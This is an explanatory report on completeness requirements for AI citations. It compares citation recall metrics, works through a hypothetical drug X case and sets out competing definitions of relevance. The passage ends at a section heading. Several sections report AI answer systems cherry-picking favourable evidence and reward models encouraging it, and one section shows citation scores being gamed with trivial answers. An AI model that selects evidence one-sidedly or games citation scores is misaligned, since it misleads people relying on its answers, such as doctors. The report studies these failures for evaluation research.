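# Requiring AI answers to cite every relevant passage

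## What does it mean to cite every relevant passage?

A completeness requirement is a rule that an AI answer must cite every relevant passage in a stated body of text, called the corpus. The corpus might be one patient's medical records, a library of research papers or the pages that a search engine has indexed. A passage is the unit of text that a system cites and a judge assesses, and it can run from a sentence to a few paragraphs. The requirement is meant to prevent answers that quote their sources accurately but mislead by quoting only the passages that favor their conclusion. Older duties of a similar kind apply to systematic reviews of research in medicine and to the disclosure of documents to the other side in a lawsuit.

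Most AI citations appear in the output of answer engines, which are search tools that write an answer instead of returning a list of links. Some commercial chatbots also supply sources automatically, while others do so only when the user asks, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) describes how answer engines work. A retrieval system, often a conventional search engine, takes the user's question and returns documents likely to contain parts of the answer. A large language model then receives the question and the documents in a prompt and writes an answer whose statements link to particular sources. A relevant passage can be left out either because the retrieval system doesn't return it or because the model doesn't use it.

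### Citations as a way of checking answers

Developers trained early AI systems to cite sources partly to help the people who graded the answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browsed the web through text commands. One command saved an extract from the current page as a reference. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the saved extracts, and human labelers compared pairs of answers. The references spared labelers from doing their own research. Judging how well a given set of sources supports a technical claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, which can be very hard. Labelers also agree with one another more often when they judge support from sources.

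But a labeler can confirm that the references support an answer without confirming that they are representative of the evidence. OpenAI used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answer that a labeler would prefer. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted score. Persuasive extracts raise that score even if they are not typical of what has been written on the subject. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure rewarded models for cherry-picking references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references "do not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence". They saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to worsen with more capable models and more subjective questions.

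DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) made answers easier to check by quoting its sources word for word, so that a rater could judge the evidence without opening a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* reports that raters marked an answer as supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". They found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of short factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that called for an explanation. Neither figure measures what the system left out. The raters saw the quotation and the title of its source. The reward model also received only the selected evidence, because the team wanted it to score answers from the same material a human user would see. An unrepresentative quotation would lower an answer's rating only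 if the rater already knew that it was unrepresentative.

Menick and colleagues wrote that quotations do not rule out cherry-picking. They gave the example of a study that seems convincing to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate its results. A quotation from the study could be exact and support the claim, but still give the reader the wrong impression.

As a remedy, both teams suggested debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. Neither team proposed requiring the answer itself to cite all the relevant evidence.

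### The example of drug X

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether drug X reduces relapse. The corpus has 10,000 passages, each from a different source, and 20 are relevant. Fourteen support the claim that the drug reduces relapse and 6 count against it. The system replies with one sentence, "Drug X reduces relapse," and cites 4 of the supporting passages. A list of sources under the answer contains those 4 and a fifth supporting passage, which the sentence does not cite.

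| Relevant passages | Support the claim | Count against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in the answer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Listed but not cited | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither listed nor cited | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total in the corpus | 14 | 6 | 20 |

A doctor who opens all four citations will find that each one supports the sentence. The sentence may well be right, since most of the relevant passages favor it. But the doctor cannot learn from the citations that the evidence is divided. The same sentence could have the same four citations if only those 4 passages supported it and 16 others counted against it, and the doctor could not tell the two cases apart by reading the four, however carefully.

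The doctor also can't tell whether the system found the 15 missing passages and left them out or never found them. *CiteEval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate citations, notes that commercial engines such as Perplexity AI and Microsoft Copilot show users the cited sources but not the full retrieval results.

A completeness requirement covers both the 10 other supporting passages and the 6 contrary ones. Leaving out the supporting passages makes the claim look less well supported than it is. It is more serious to leave out the contrary ones, because that hides a disagreement from someone about to prescribe the drug.

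Users have noticed this kind of selection in deployed products. Venkit and colleagues watched 21 people with doctoral-level or professional expertise use three answer engines and Google, and 19 of them complained of cherry-picking. One said that a source contained both pros and cons, but the engine had taken only the arguments it needed. Users have to open the source to notice this, and the participants seldom did. They clicked on about one source on average with an answer engine and about four with Google. On debate questions worded to agree with their own opinions, the average fell to 0.48 clicks, compared with 1.72 on questions worded to disagree. The sample is small and the products date from 2024, but it is discouraging that people checked least when the answer was likely to please them.

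### Three demands on citations

There is no settled vocabulary for what citations should do. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence, catalogued 300 evaluation metrics and described the field's terminology and standards as fragmented. Three demands need to be kept apart:

- Each citation supports the statement to which it belongs.
- Each statement that needs a citation has one.
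- The citations include every relevant passage in the corpus.

Current systems often cite sources that don't support their statements. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of search-based language models, found that 30.6% of citations distorted their sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors through systems made of several AI agents, describes a bad case in which an agent invented an entire workflow for one of Google's cloud services, including commands absent from the official documentation, and cited that documentation for it. In the drug X answer, by contrast, all four citations support the sentence.

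Whether each statement has a citation is a separate question, and answering it requires deciding which statements need one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses a prompt to have a judge model decide whether a sentence from an answer needs a citation. In the usability study by Venkit and colleagues, 18 of the 21 participants objected to claims with no citation. The drug X answer passes this check as well, because its only sentence has four citations.

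The answer about drug X cites only 4 of the 20 relevant passages, so it fails the demand for every relevant passage. In the study of search engines, precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the system returns. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support their statements, and passage recall is the share of all the relevant passages in the corpus that the answer cites. A completeness requirement demands passage recall of 100%. Most AI papers use "citation recall" to mean the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, which this report calls statement support.

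For some claims, the demands are harder to separate. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher." A system could support that claim only by checking the occupations of every president, so no single quotation is enough. Similarly, support for "No study has found that drug X increases relapse" depends on how much of the corpus the system has covered. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) examines how language models reason about such claims. In one test condition, the model must describe the scope of the question and the scope of the evidence, and may mark the evidence as complete only if it covers the whole question. Partial, sampled or unspecified coverage counts as incomplete. This produces a statement about coverage rather than a full set of citations, but an answer that met a completeness requirement would need a similar statement.

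An answer can cite every relevant passage in its corpus and still be false, because the corpus itself may be mistaken or incomplete. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. If no document in the corpus contradicts that answer, requiring the system to cite every relevant passage would not correct the error.

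### Who has proposed a completeness requirement

The closest explicit proposal comes from Venkit and colleagues, whose 16 design recommendations for answer engines include "Cite All Relevant Sources for a Claim". Participants had found it confusing when an engine cited one source for a claim that clearly needed several. The recommendation is to cite all relevant sources "wherever necessary", so that users can see the breadth of support for a claim. This is narrower than a completeness requirement because it lets the engine decide where full citation is necessary, doesn't specify a corpus, and is meant only to show support. An engine could follow it in the drug X case by citing all 14 supporting passages and none of the 6 contrary ones. Venkit and colleagues address one-sidedness separately, by recommending balanced answers to leading questions.

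Their list also includes an opposing recommendation, to present only necessary sources. They pair both recommendations with the same metric, the share of listed sources that an answer needs to support its statements. Each additional source that repeats existing support lowers that share. Their measure of citation thoroughness, also used in *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research tools, is closer to measuring completeness. Of all the cases where a listed source supports a statement in the answer, it measures the share that the answer cites. For drug X, it would count the fifth passage but not the 15 that the answer never lists.

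Some designers deliberately aim for fewer citations. *SPIRE* (2026), which presents a method for retrieving evidence from structured documents, includes a prompt that tells the model to select the minimal set of passages that provide evidence. One clear passage could satisfy that instruction for drug X. Such rules have some justification, because checking citations takes time. A participant in the usability study said that an answer with 300 sources would not help, since each one would still need checking.

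Other researchers have looked for missing evidence without requiring an answer to cite all of it. *EJAI* (2026), a study of civic AI and the environmental effects of data centers, uses a judge model to check whether a source or an answer covers a given sub-question. One good passage can be enough to pass this test of content. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports a check on a closed corpus, the records of patients with a blood cancer. Two reviewers divided 96 answers between them and judged whether the cited documents fully supported each one. When support fell short, the reviewer determined whether the system had retrieved a relevant document but not used it properly, had failed to retrieve it, or had faced a question that the record could not answer. The reviewers looked for missing documents only after finding inadequate support, so an answer with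 four good citations, like the one about drug X, might never have prompted a search.

As of December 2026, no AI laboratory or regulator appears to require that answers cite every relevant passage. The laboratories' published commitments are more general. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the company's public description of desired model behavior around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) aims for Claude models to be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. A deliberately one-sided set of citations would be hard to reconcile with either aim, but neither is specific enough to determine how many of the 20 passages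 about drug X an answer must cite.

A duty of disclosure need not extend to every passage. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues for a duty of candour like that of trustees and other fiduciaries, who must disclose the material facts a person needs to protect their own interests. The paper applies this duty to changes in AI assistants, such as model updates and altered personas, not to the evidence behind an answer. If the duty also covered evidence, the doctor would have a strong claim to be told about the 6 contrary passages, but a much weaker claim to a citation for each of the 14 that agree.

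## What do citation recall scores measure?

A recall score is the fraction of required items that a system returned, cited or mentioned. Papers on AI citations differ in which items they count. Most count the statements in the answer, some count the links between those statements and the sources listed under the answer, and a few count documents or facts in a corpus. Only a score that counts items in the corpus can detect evidence that the answer neither cites nor lists.

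### Support for the answer's own statements

Citation recall usually means the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support. The definition comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), in which human annotators graded four answer engines. The researchers split each answer into sentences, and annotators excluded those that made no claim about the outside world, such as questions to the user, but kept obvious claims such as "The Pope is Catholic". For each remaining sentence, an annotator judged whether the cited pages together fully supported it.

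statement support = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that make a claim about the world

Citation precision has the number of citations, N, at the bottom:

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

F is the number of citations that fully support their sentence. P is the number that support only part of it, counted only when no single citation fully supports the sentence but its citations together do. Suppose a sentence says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count toward P. In another of the paper's examples, three sentences have eight citations in total, and each sentence has exactly one that fully supports it. Statement support is therefore 3/3 and citation precision is 3/8.

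Liu and colleagues note that an answer citing every page on the internet for every sentence would probably have high recall and low precision. It would also satisfy a completeness requirement, though nobody could use it.

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues replaced the annotators with an entailment model, which takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first implies the second and 0 otherwise. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, imply it. The answer's recall score is the average over its statements. For precision, a citation counts as irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it. Redundant citations that each support the statement alone therefore carry no penalty. The team wanted to allow them because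 writers often cite several sources for credibility, and readers may welcome that for critical claims such as medical advice. But the team allowed at most three citations per statement, because more did not usually help. Under that limit, the one-sentence answer about drug X would have to drop one of its four citations.

Gao and colleagues also tried to game their own scores. An answer made up of the first two sentences of the top search result, citing that result, had almost perfect citation scores. Only a separate measure of correctness showed how little it covered. Citation scores can also rise in ordinary use without an improvement in correctness. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the team had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest statement support. Average support rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while the share of expected short answers that appeared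 in the text stayed at about 40%.

In 2026, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* still treated statement support, under the name citation recall, as the standard metric for citation quality in deep research reports. In the paper's own method, a judge model first extracts every span in an agent's input that supports a given sentence, including redundant ones. But the final test checks only whether the spans from the cited sources are enough to support the sentence. An agent that had read all 14 passages in favor of drug X and cited 4 would pass. The paper's error label "insufficient citations" means that the citations do not fully support the sentence, not that they leave out other supporting passages.

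The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual exercise in which research teams test their systems on shared questions and a shared corpus, uses a graded version. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes "weighted recall", which gives a sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In the paper's example, a three-sentence answer has one sentence fully supported, one partly supported and one without a citation. Its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 50%, and its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 75%. To save effort, assessors check only the first document that each sentence cites. In the drug X answer, they would check one of the four citations and none of the 16 relevant passages that the answer does not cite.

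### Links to the listed sources

*DeepTRACE* computes citation thoroughness from two matrices, each with a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every listed source. In the citation matrix, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the factual support matrix, a cell is 1 if a judge model labels the source as supporting the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Multiplying the matrices cell by cell leaves a 1 wherever a citation is accurate.

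citation accuracy = accurate citations ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = accurate citations ÷ all supporting links

Citation accuracy is another name for citation precision. In the paper's worked example, an answer with seven statements and five sources contains seven citations. Four of them are accurate, so accuracy is 4/7. The support matrix has ten links between a statement and a source that supports it, so thoroughness is 4/10.

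The support matrix depends on the judge model, whose verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases. The calculation leaves out about 15% of the web addresses because the researchers could not extract text from them.

Thoroughness counts support that the answer failed to cite, but only from the list of sources, which the system being scored chooses. The drug X answer scores 4/5, and it could raise this to 4/4 by deleting the fifth source. Adding the six contrary passages to the list without citing them would leave the score at 4/5, because they do not support the sentence. For debate questions, *DeepTRACE* has a separate test of balance, which marks an answer as one-sided unless it contains statements on both sides, but one dissenting sentence is enough to pass.

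### Recall against a known set of documents

Measuring passage recall requires knowing which passages in the corpus are relevant. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) made this possible by having language models write the corpus. Each corpus has a topic, such as three students discussing an exam. A model divides the topic into subtopics, such as managing stress, and invents several "insights" for each one, which are specific pieces of information that mention a number, a date or a named thing. A model then writes each document, in about 750 words, to include every insight in a randomly drawn set. The finished corpus has about 100 documents, and each insight appears in at least five. Because the researchers control which insights go into which documents, they know every document that a summary should cite for each insight.

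The system being tested answers a question about one subtopic in bullet points, with citations. It knows how many bullet points to write, because longer summaries would otherwise have an advantage. The paper works through a summary on exam stress for which there are three reference insights:

| Reference insight | Coverage | Documents containing it | Documents cited | Correct citations | Precision | Recall |
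|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in 25-minute blocks with breaks | 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Use a meditation app each morning | 50 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 67% |
| Breathe deeply before bed | 0 | 7 | none | 0 | n/a | n/a |

Coverage is 100 if a bullet point fully conveys the insight, 50 if it does so partly and 0 if none does. The average here is 50. For each covered insight, the citation score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as F1:

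F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 29 for the study blocks and 73 for the meditation app, and the summary's citation score is their average, 51. A joint score of 22 comes from multiplying coverage by F1 for each insight and averaging over all three, with 0 for the one that the summary missed.

The recall column measures nearly the same thing as passage recall, but it counts whole documents instead of passages. The citation score averages only over the insights the summary covers, so the seven documents on breathing exercises do not lower it. The summary cited 5 of the 18 insight-document pairs, so it would score 28% if every pair counted equally.

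Four annotators scoring the same summaries reached an average correlation of 0.77 on coverage, so people can apply the scheme fairly consistently. Its main limitation here is that it records only whether a document contains an insight, not whether one document is evidence against another. A summary that omitted documents at random could therefore score the same as one that omitted every document that contradicted its claims.

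In a real corpus, people have to judge which documents are relevant. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, has a fixed set of documents and a human-verified list of evidence documents for each question. It defines recall as the share of listed documents that the agent retrieved at any point in its search. An agent could score 100% on this retrieval recall and still cite only one document.

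### Scores for the drug X answer

The answer about drug X scores anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the measure.

| Measure | What it counts | Fraction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | Citations that support the sentence, out of all citations | 4/4 | 100% |
| Statement support | Sentences that their citations fully support, out of all sentences | 1/1 | 100% |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting links cited, out of supporting links to listed sources | 4/5 | 80% |
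| Recall of supporting passages | Supporting passages cited, out of those in the corpus | 4/14 | 29% |
| Passage recall | Relevant passages cited, out of those in the corpus | 4/20 | 20% |
| Recall of opposing passages | Contrary passages cited, out of those in the corpus | 0/6 | 0% |

Most papers would report this answer's citation recall as 100%. Its retrieval recall is unknown. It is 25% if the system retrieved only the 5 listed passages, and 100% if the system retrieved all 20 relevant passages but listed only 5.

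Passage recall alone does not show that the answer is one-sided. An answer that described the disagreement and cited two passages from each side would also score 4/20. If an answer cited all 14 supporting passages and no contrary ones, its score would rise to 14/20, or 70%, but the doctor still wouldn't learn of the disagreement from it. Anyone using passage recall to detect cherry-picking needs to report recall separately for each side.

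### Recall of facts

Another family of scores checks whether an answer contains the expected facts, regardless of its citations. TREC calls such a fact a nugget. A nugget is vital if a good answer must contain it, and "okay" if it is useful but not essential. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, give the formula for the strict score:

strict vital nugget recall = vital nuggets that the answer fully conveys ÷ all vital nuggets

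A nugget that the answer conveys only in part earns nothing. A second version of the score uses all nuggets, vital and okay.

In the 2025 track, several language models each proposed nuggets from documents judged to be at least related to the question, and GPT-4.1 merged the proposals and removed duplicates. In some conditions, assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then edited the list. Finally, a model or an assessor marked each nugget as fully, partly or not supported by the answer. The same report by Upadhyay and colleagues uses "recall" for three things: the sentences that citations support, the relevant passages among a search system's top 100 results, and the vital nuggets in an answer.

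Suppose the vital nuggets for drug X are that most studies found fewer relapses and that some found no benefit. The existing answer conveys at most the first. Adding "although some studies found no benefit" would supply the second without a new citation. This would help the doctor and rightly raise the answer's nugget score. But to meet a completeness requirement, the answer would also have to cite the evidence for the added clause.

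Some researchers avoid making a list by fixing the number of facts in advance. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced this measure in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). If S is the number of facts in the answer that an external source supports, and K is the chosen target, then:

recall at K = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1

In the F1@K score, K is the number of supported facts that an answer needs for full recall, as *FactReasoner* (2025) explains. Precision is the number of supported facts divided by the number of supported and unsupported facts, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same approach on the grounds that it is infeasible to define every fact expected in an answer to an open-ended question. Gao and colleagues similarly count five correct items as full recall when the answer is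 a list, because users often want only a few examples.

A fixed target measures how much an answer contains, not what it leaves out. With K set at 10, an answer could state ten accurate facts from the passages in favor of drug X, omit all the contrary evidence and still score 100%. The one-sentence answer would score 10% with the same target and 100% with K set at 1.

### Comparing an answer with its corpus

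Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, object that a suitable K is hard to choose and that the resulting score doesn't identify the missing facts. They compare the answer with a given set of texts instead, on the assumption that those texts contain all the key information. Their score is:

comprehensiveness = covered statements ÷ (covered statements + missing statements)

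They tested three ways of finding the covered and missing statements.

The entailment method has a language model break the answer and the texts into single factual statements. The model rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, rates those from the texts for relevance to the question on a scale of 1 to 5, and discards any below 3.5. It then compares the statements in pairs, records which ones imply others, and merges those that imply each other. A statement from the texts counts as covered if something in the answer implies it, directly or through a chain of other statements. The method also lists the smallest set of additions that would make the answer complete. The drawback is the amount of computation. For an answer with 10 statements and texts with 100, the model must judge 11,900 relations. It also judges each pair without the surrounding text.

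In the question-answering method, a model writes questions about the facts in the tested answer and the texts, and removes irrelevant questions. The model answers each remaining question from each text and from the tested answer. It compares only replies to the same question, which requires far fewer comparisons. A text's reply counts as missing if nothing in the tested answer implies it.

In the direct method, the model receives the question, the texts and the answer in one prompt and lists the facts that the answer covers and those it omits. This method costs the least to run but shows the least about how the model reached its result.

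To test the methods, the researchers needed answers known to be incomplete. They took 1,200 cases from WikiContradict, a question-and-answer dataset built on pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages. People had labeled each answer as reflecting both passages, one or neither. A method's score matches the label if it is exactly 1 for both, between 0 and 1 for one, and exactly 0 for neither. The researchers also took 500 cases from ConflictBank, each with one text stating a fact and three stating a false alternative, and scored the fact and the alternative as if they were answers. A strict test required exact scores, such as 1 against an agreeing text and 0 against a disagreeing one. A looser test required only that agreeing texts produce higher scores than disagreeing ones. The result was the average of the two tests.

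Each method ran with five open-weight language models, for 15 variants in total. Averaged over both datasets, the best direct variant matched the labels at a rate of 0.85 and the best question-answering variant at 0.81. The entailment method did worse than both, probably because it evaluates statements out of context. The direct method's average result varied more between models, with a standard deviation of 0.044 against 0.009 for question answering. The direct method also seemed more prone to errors caused by irrelevant material in ConflictBank's longer texts.

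These results are encouraging for detecting one-sided answers because the test cases are disagreements between sources. But the labels are coarse, so when a WikiContradict answer reflects one of two passages, scores of 0.01 and 0.99 both count as matches. The match rates show that the methods can often distinguish complete, partial and empty answers, but they provide little evidence about whether a score of 0.7 is accurate. The texts were also few and closely related to the question, unlike those in a corpus of 10,000 passages.

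Like nugget recall, comprehensiveness counts content rather than citations. If the 14 supporting passages about drug X all make the same claim, the entailment method merges them into one statement. If the 6 contrary passages also agree, they become a second statement, and the answer scores 1/2. A reader who wants to know whether the evidence is divided may find this score more informative than 4/20, but it does not show how much evidence is on each side.

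### The denominator problem

To detect what an answer omitted from a corpus, a recall score needs a list of what the answer should have included. The length of the list is the denominator, and the score depends on who writes the list and how finely they divide its contents into items.

Even a careful human list of relevant documents can have more than one defensible length. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that BrowseComp-Plus has two lists for each question. The broader list contains documents on the question's topic, 6.10 on average. The narrower one contains only documents that are sufficient to derive the answer, 2.90 on average. If a question has six documents on the broader list and three on the narrower, an agent that retrieves just those three has a recall of 50% measured against the broader list and 100% against the narrower.

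Lists of facts also vary. Pradeep and colleagues found that fully automatic lists averaged about 18 nuggets per question, compared with about 14 when people wrote or edited them. In their example, one answer to a question about the part African rulers played in the triangular slave trade was scored on five sample nuggets from each of two lists. The automatic sample has four vital nuggets, and a model found that the answer fully conveyed two of them. The human-edited sample has one vital nugget, which an assessor found in the answer. It also has separate okay nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, none of which the assessor found. On these samples, strict vital recall is 50% with the automatic list and 100% with the edited one. When all nuggets are counted, the automatic list gives the higher score, 40% compared with 20%. Some of the difference may come from using different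 judges, but much of it comes from how each list divides and ranks the same history.

Dejl and colleagues saw the effect across a whole experiment, in which answers by the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 for comprehensiveness with the question-answering method and 0.83 with the direct one. They say the gap arises because the question-answering method divides the texts more finely, which produces more facts for an answer to miss. Scores for factual precision have the same weakness. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore, which measures how many of a text's claims are accurate, changes with how the text is split into claims.

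Counting passages instead of facts doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to decide how to divide the corpus into passages. Gao and colleagues used passages of 100 words, while the commercial engines of the time cited whole web pages. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a search method for research agents, uses passages of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts a new one every 768 tokens. Neighboring passages overlap by up to 256 tokens so that text near a boundary keeps its context. This is sensible for searching, but a relevant sentence in the overlap belongs to two passages, and a simple count would require an answer to cite both.

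A similar problem arises when a fact appears in several places. If the list names only one location, a citation to an equally good copy looks like a mistake. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) addresses this for long visual documents by trying to list every location. The language model Claude searched each document for further instances of the facts in the reference answer, and human reviewers checked 30 questions from each of two benchmarks. Claude's list included 87% of the instances that both reviewers accepted on one benchmark but only 58% on the other, where searching the text had missed copies. A citation score based on the second list would omit over two-fifths of the accepted instances from its denominator.

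For drug X, counting trials instead of passages could raise or lower the score, depending on which passages describe the same trial. If the 4 cited passages describe four different trials, the 10 uncited supporting passages only repeat those results, and the 6 contrary passages each describe a trial of their own, the answer cites 4 of 10 trials, or 40%. If the 4 cited passages all describe one trial and the other 16 each describe a different one, the answer cites 1 of 17 trials, or 6%. Passage recall is 20% in both cases.

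Recall scores can still rank systems, because a questionable list affects every system scored against it. Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings from fully automatic nugget scores with rankings that relied on human editing and judgment, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With scores averaged over all questions, tau was 0.887 for strict vital recall. When they ranked the systems separately on each question, the average tau fell to 0.490, and they concluded that their framework was inadequate for debugging individual answers. A completeness requirement applies to individual answers, so a good average might help a hospital choose between two products, but it would be weak evidence that a particular answer about drug X had left nothing out.

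## When does a passage count as relevant?

The drug X example simply stipulates that 20 of the 10,000 passages are relevant. Anyone checking a real answer would need a definition of relevance. Four common ones give different results for these kinds of passage:

- a duplicate, which reports the same trial result as a passage that the answer cites
- a retracted study, which its journal has withdrawn because the data were unreliable
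- background material, such as an explanation of how trials define a relapse
- a passage that matters only in combination with another

Suppose one passage says that batches 400 to 499 of drug X contained no active ingredient, and another says that a trial of the drug used batch 412. Neither passage alone is evidence about relapse, but together they discredit that trial, which found no benefit.

### Four definitions

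The loosest definition counts a passage as relevant if it is on the same topic as the question. This is easy to apply, and a search engine can approximate it by matching words or meanings. The duplicate, the retracted study and the background material all count. The notice about faulty batches might not, because it doesn't mention relapse. The result also depends on how broadly the topic is described. A passage about the price of drug X is relevant if the topic is drug X, but not if the topic is drug X and relapse.

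In American courts, evidence is relevant under Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023) if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome of the case. The evidence need not prove anything by itself. The committee that drafted the rule quoted a textbook's remark that "A brick is not a wall". Rule 401 covers what the parties may present at trial, but separate standards determine which documents they must disclose beforehand.

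The same idea has a mathematical form:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a trial would report fewer relapses 80% of the time if drug X works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of that report is 80/20, or 4. A doctor who thought it 50% likely that drug X works, which is odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second such trial found no benefit, its ratio would be 20/80, or 1/4, and the doctor should return to 50%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant because it doesn't change the odds.

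Any ratio other than 1 makes the evidence relevant, even if the change is small. A ratio of 1.02 would move the doctor from 50% to about 50.5%, so many more than 20 of the 10,000 passages might qualify. Courts can work with such a low threshold because Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as wasted time substantially outweigh its value. A completeness requirement that used Rule 401's threshold without an exclusion like Rule 403's would produce very long answers.

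Under the probability definition, a duplicate is relevant if the judge considers it alone, but it has a ratio of 1 for a reader who has already seen the original. A reader who mistook it for a second trial would multiply the odds by 4 twice and reach 16 to 1, or 94%, when the evidence justifies only 80%. Rule 403 lists "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence" among the grounds for exclusion. A retracted study has a ratio of 1 if its data were invented without regard to the drug's real effect. But the retraction notice is relevant to anyone who has read the study, because it should take them from 80% back to 50%. Background material may not change the probability at all, but according to the committee's notes, courts universally admit it as an aid to understanding.

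Combinations are harder for this definition. In Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon measures relevance as the difference that a piece of evidence makes to a claim's probability, given the background evidence:

relevance = probability given the background and the new evidence − probability given the background alone

Salmon retells an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which ten chess players have equal chances of winning a tournament and five of them are men. Three of the five local players are men, so learning that a local player won raises the probability that a man won from 1/2 to 3/5. Learning that a junior won has the same effect, because three of the five juniors are men. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so someone who learns both facts should lower the probability to 1/3.

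Two passages can therefore each support a claim on their own but count against it together. An assessor who labels passages one at a time would mark both as supporting. This is a serious problem for any measure of completeness that relies on separate labels, although Salmon's example shows only that such reversals can happen, not that they are common.

Cohen (1994), in *Some steps towards a general theory of relevance*, argues that the probabilistic analysis does not fit legal or moral relevance. Cohen instead proposes that something is relevant to a question if it is a reason, though perhaps an incomplete one, for accepting or rejecting an answer. An assessor using this definition does not have to estimate probabilities, but must still decide how weak a reason can be and still count.

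William Cooper proposed a logical definition of relevance in 1971. For a yes-or-no question, it begins with two statements, one for each answer. A premise set is a group of sentences from the corpus that logically implies one of these statements, and it is minimal if removing any sentence would break the implication. A sentence is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal premise set. A document is relevant if it contains a relevant sentence.

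Suppose the question is whether children may take drug X. One sentence says that the regulator allows drug X for everyone who may take drug W, and another says that children may take drug W. Neither sentence answers the question alone, but together they imply a yes, so Cooper's definition counts both as relevant. It also counts evidence for either answer, so a system required to cite every relevant passage could not cite only the favorable ones. Duplicates count too, because each copy can replace the other in a minimal set. Sentences from a retracted study count if they imply an answer, because reliability is not part of the definition. Background material counts only if the argument needs it as a premise.

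The main weakness is that most evidence doesn't logically imply a conclusion. Even 14 favorable trials do not imply that drug X reduces relapse, so all 20 passages could fail the test unless the corpus also stated a rule for drawing conclusions from trials. Contradictions are another problem, because in classical logic two contradictory sentences imply every statement and so could form a minimal premise set for an unrelated question. A usable version of the test would have to require premise sets to be consistent.

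Under the fourth definition, a passage is relevant if it is useful given what the answer already cites. Salmon's formula can express part of this if the background evidence is the passages already cited, since a duplicate then has no relevance. But usefulness also depends on the reader. A specialist doesn't need the definition of a relapse, while a doctor who once relied on the retracted study needs to know about the retraction. The order in which a system considers passages matters too. Neither passage about the faulty batches is useful until the answer cites the other, so a system that added one useful passage at a time could reject both.

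| Definition | Duplicate | Retracted study | Background | Relevant only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it mentions the topic |
| Changes the probability, judged alone | Yes | No, if its data are worthless | Usually not | No |
| In a minimal premise set | Yes | Yes, if it implies an answer | Only if the argument needs it | Yes |
| Useful given the citations | No | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Yes, once the answer cites the other passage |

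None of the definitions is right for every purpose. The one based on a change in probability comes closest for detecting one-sided answers, provided the assessor considers passages together where necessary and sets a minimum size for the change.

### Every passage or every distinct piece of evidence

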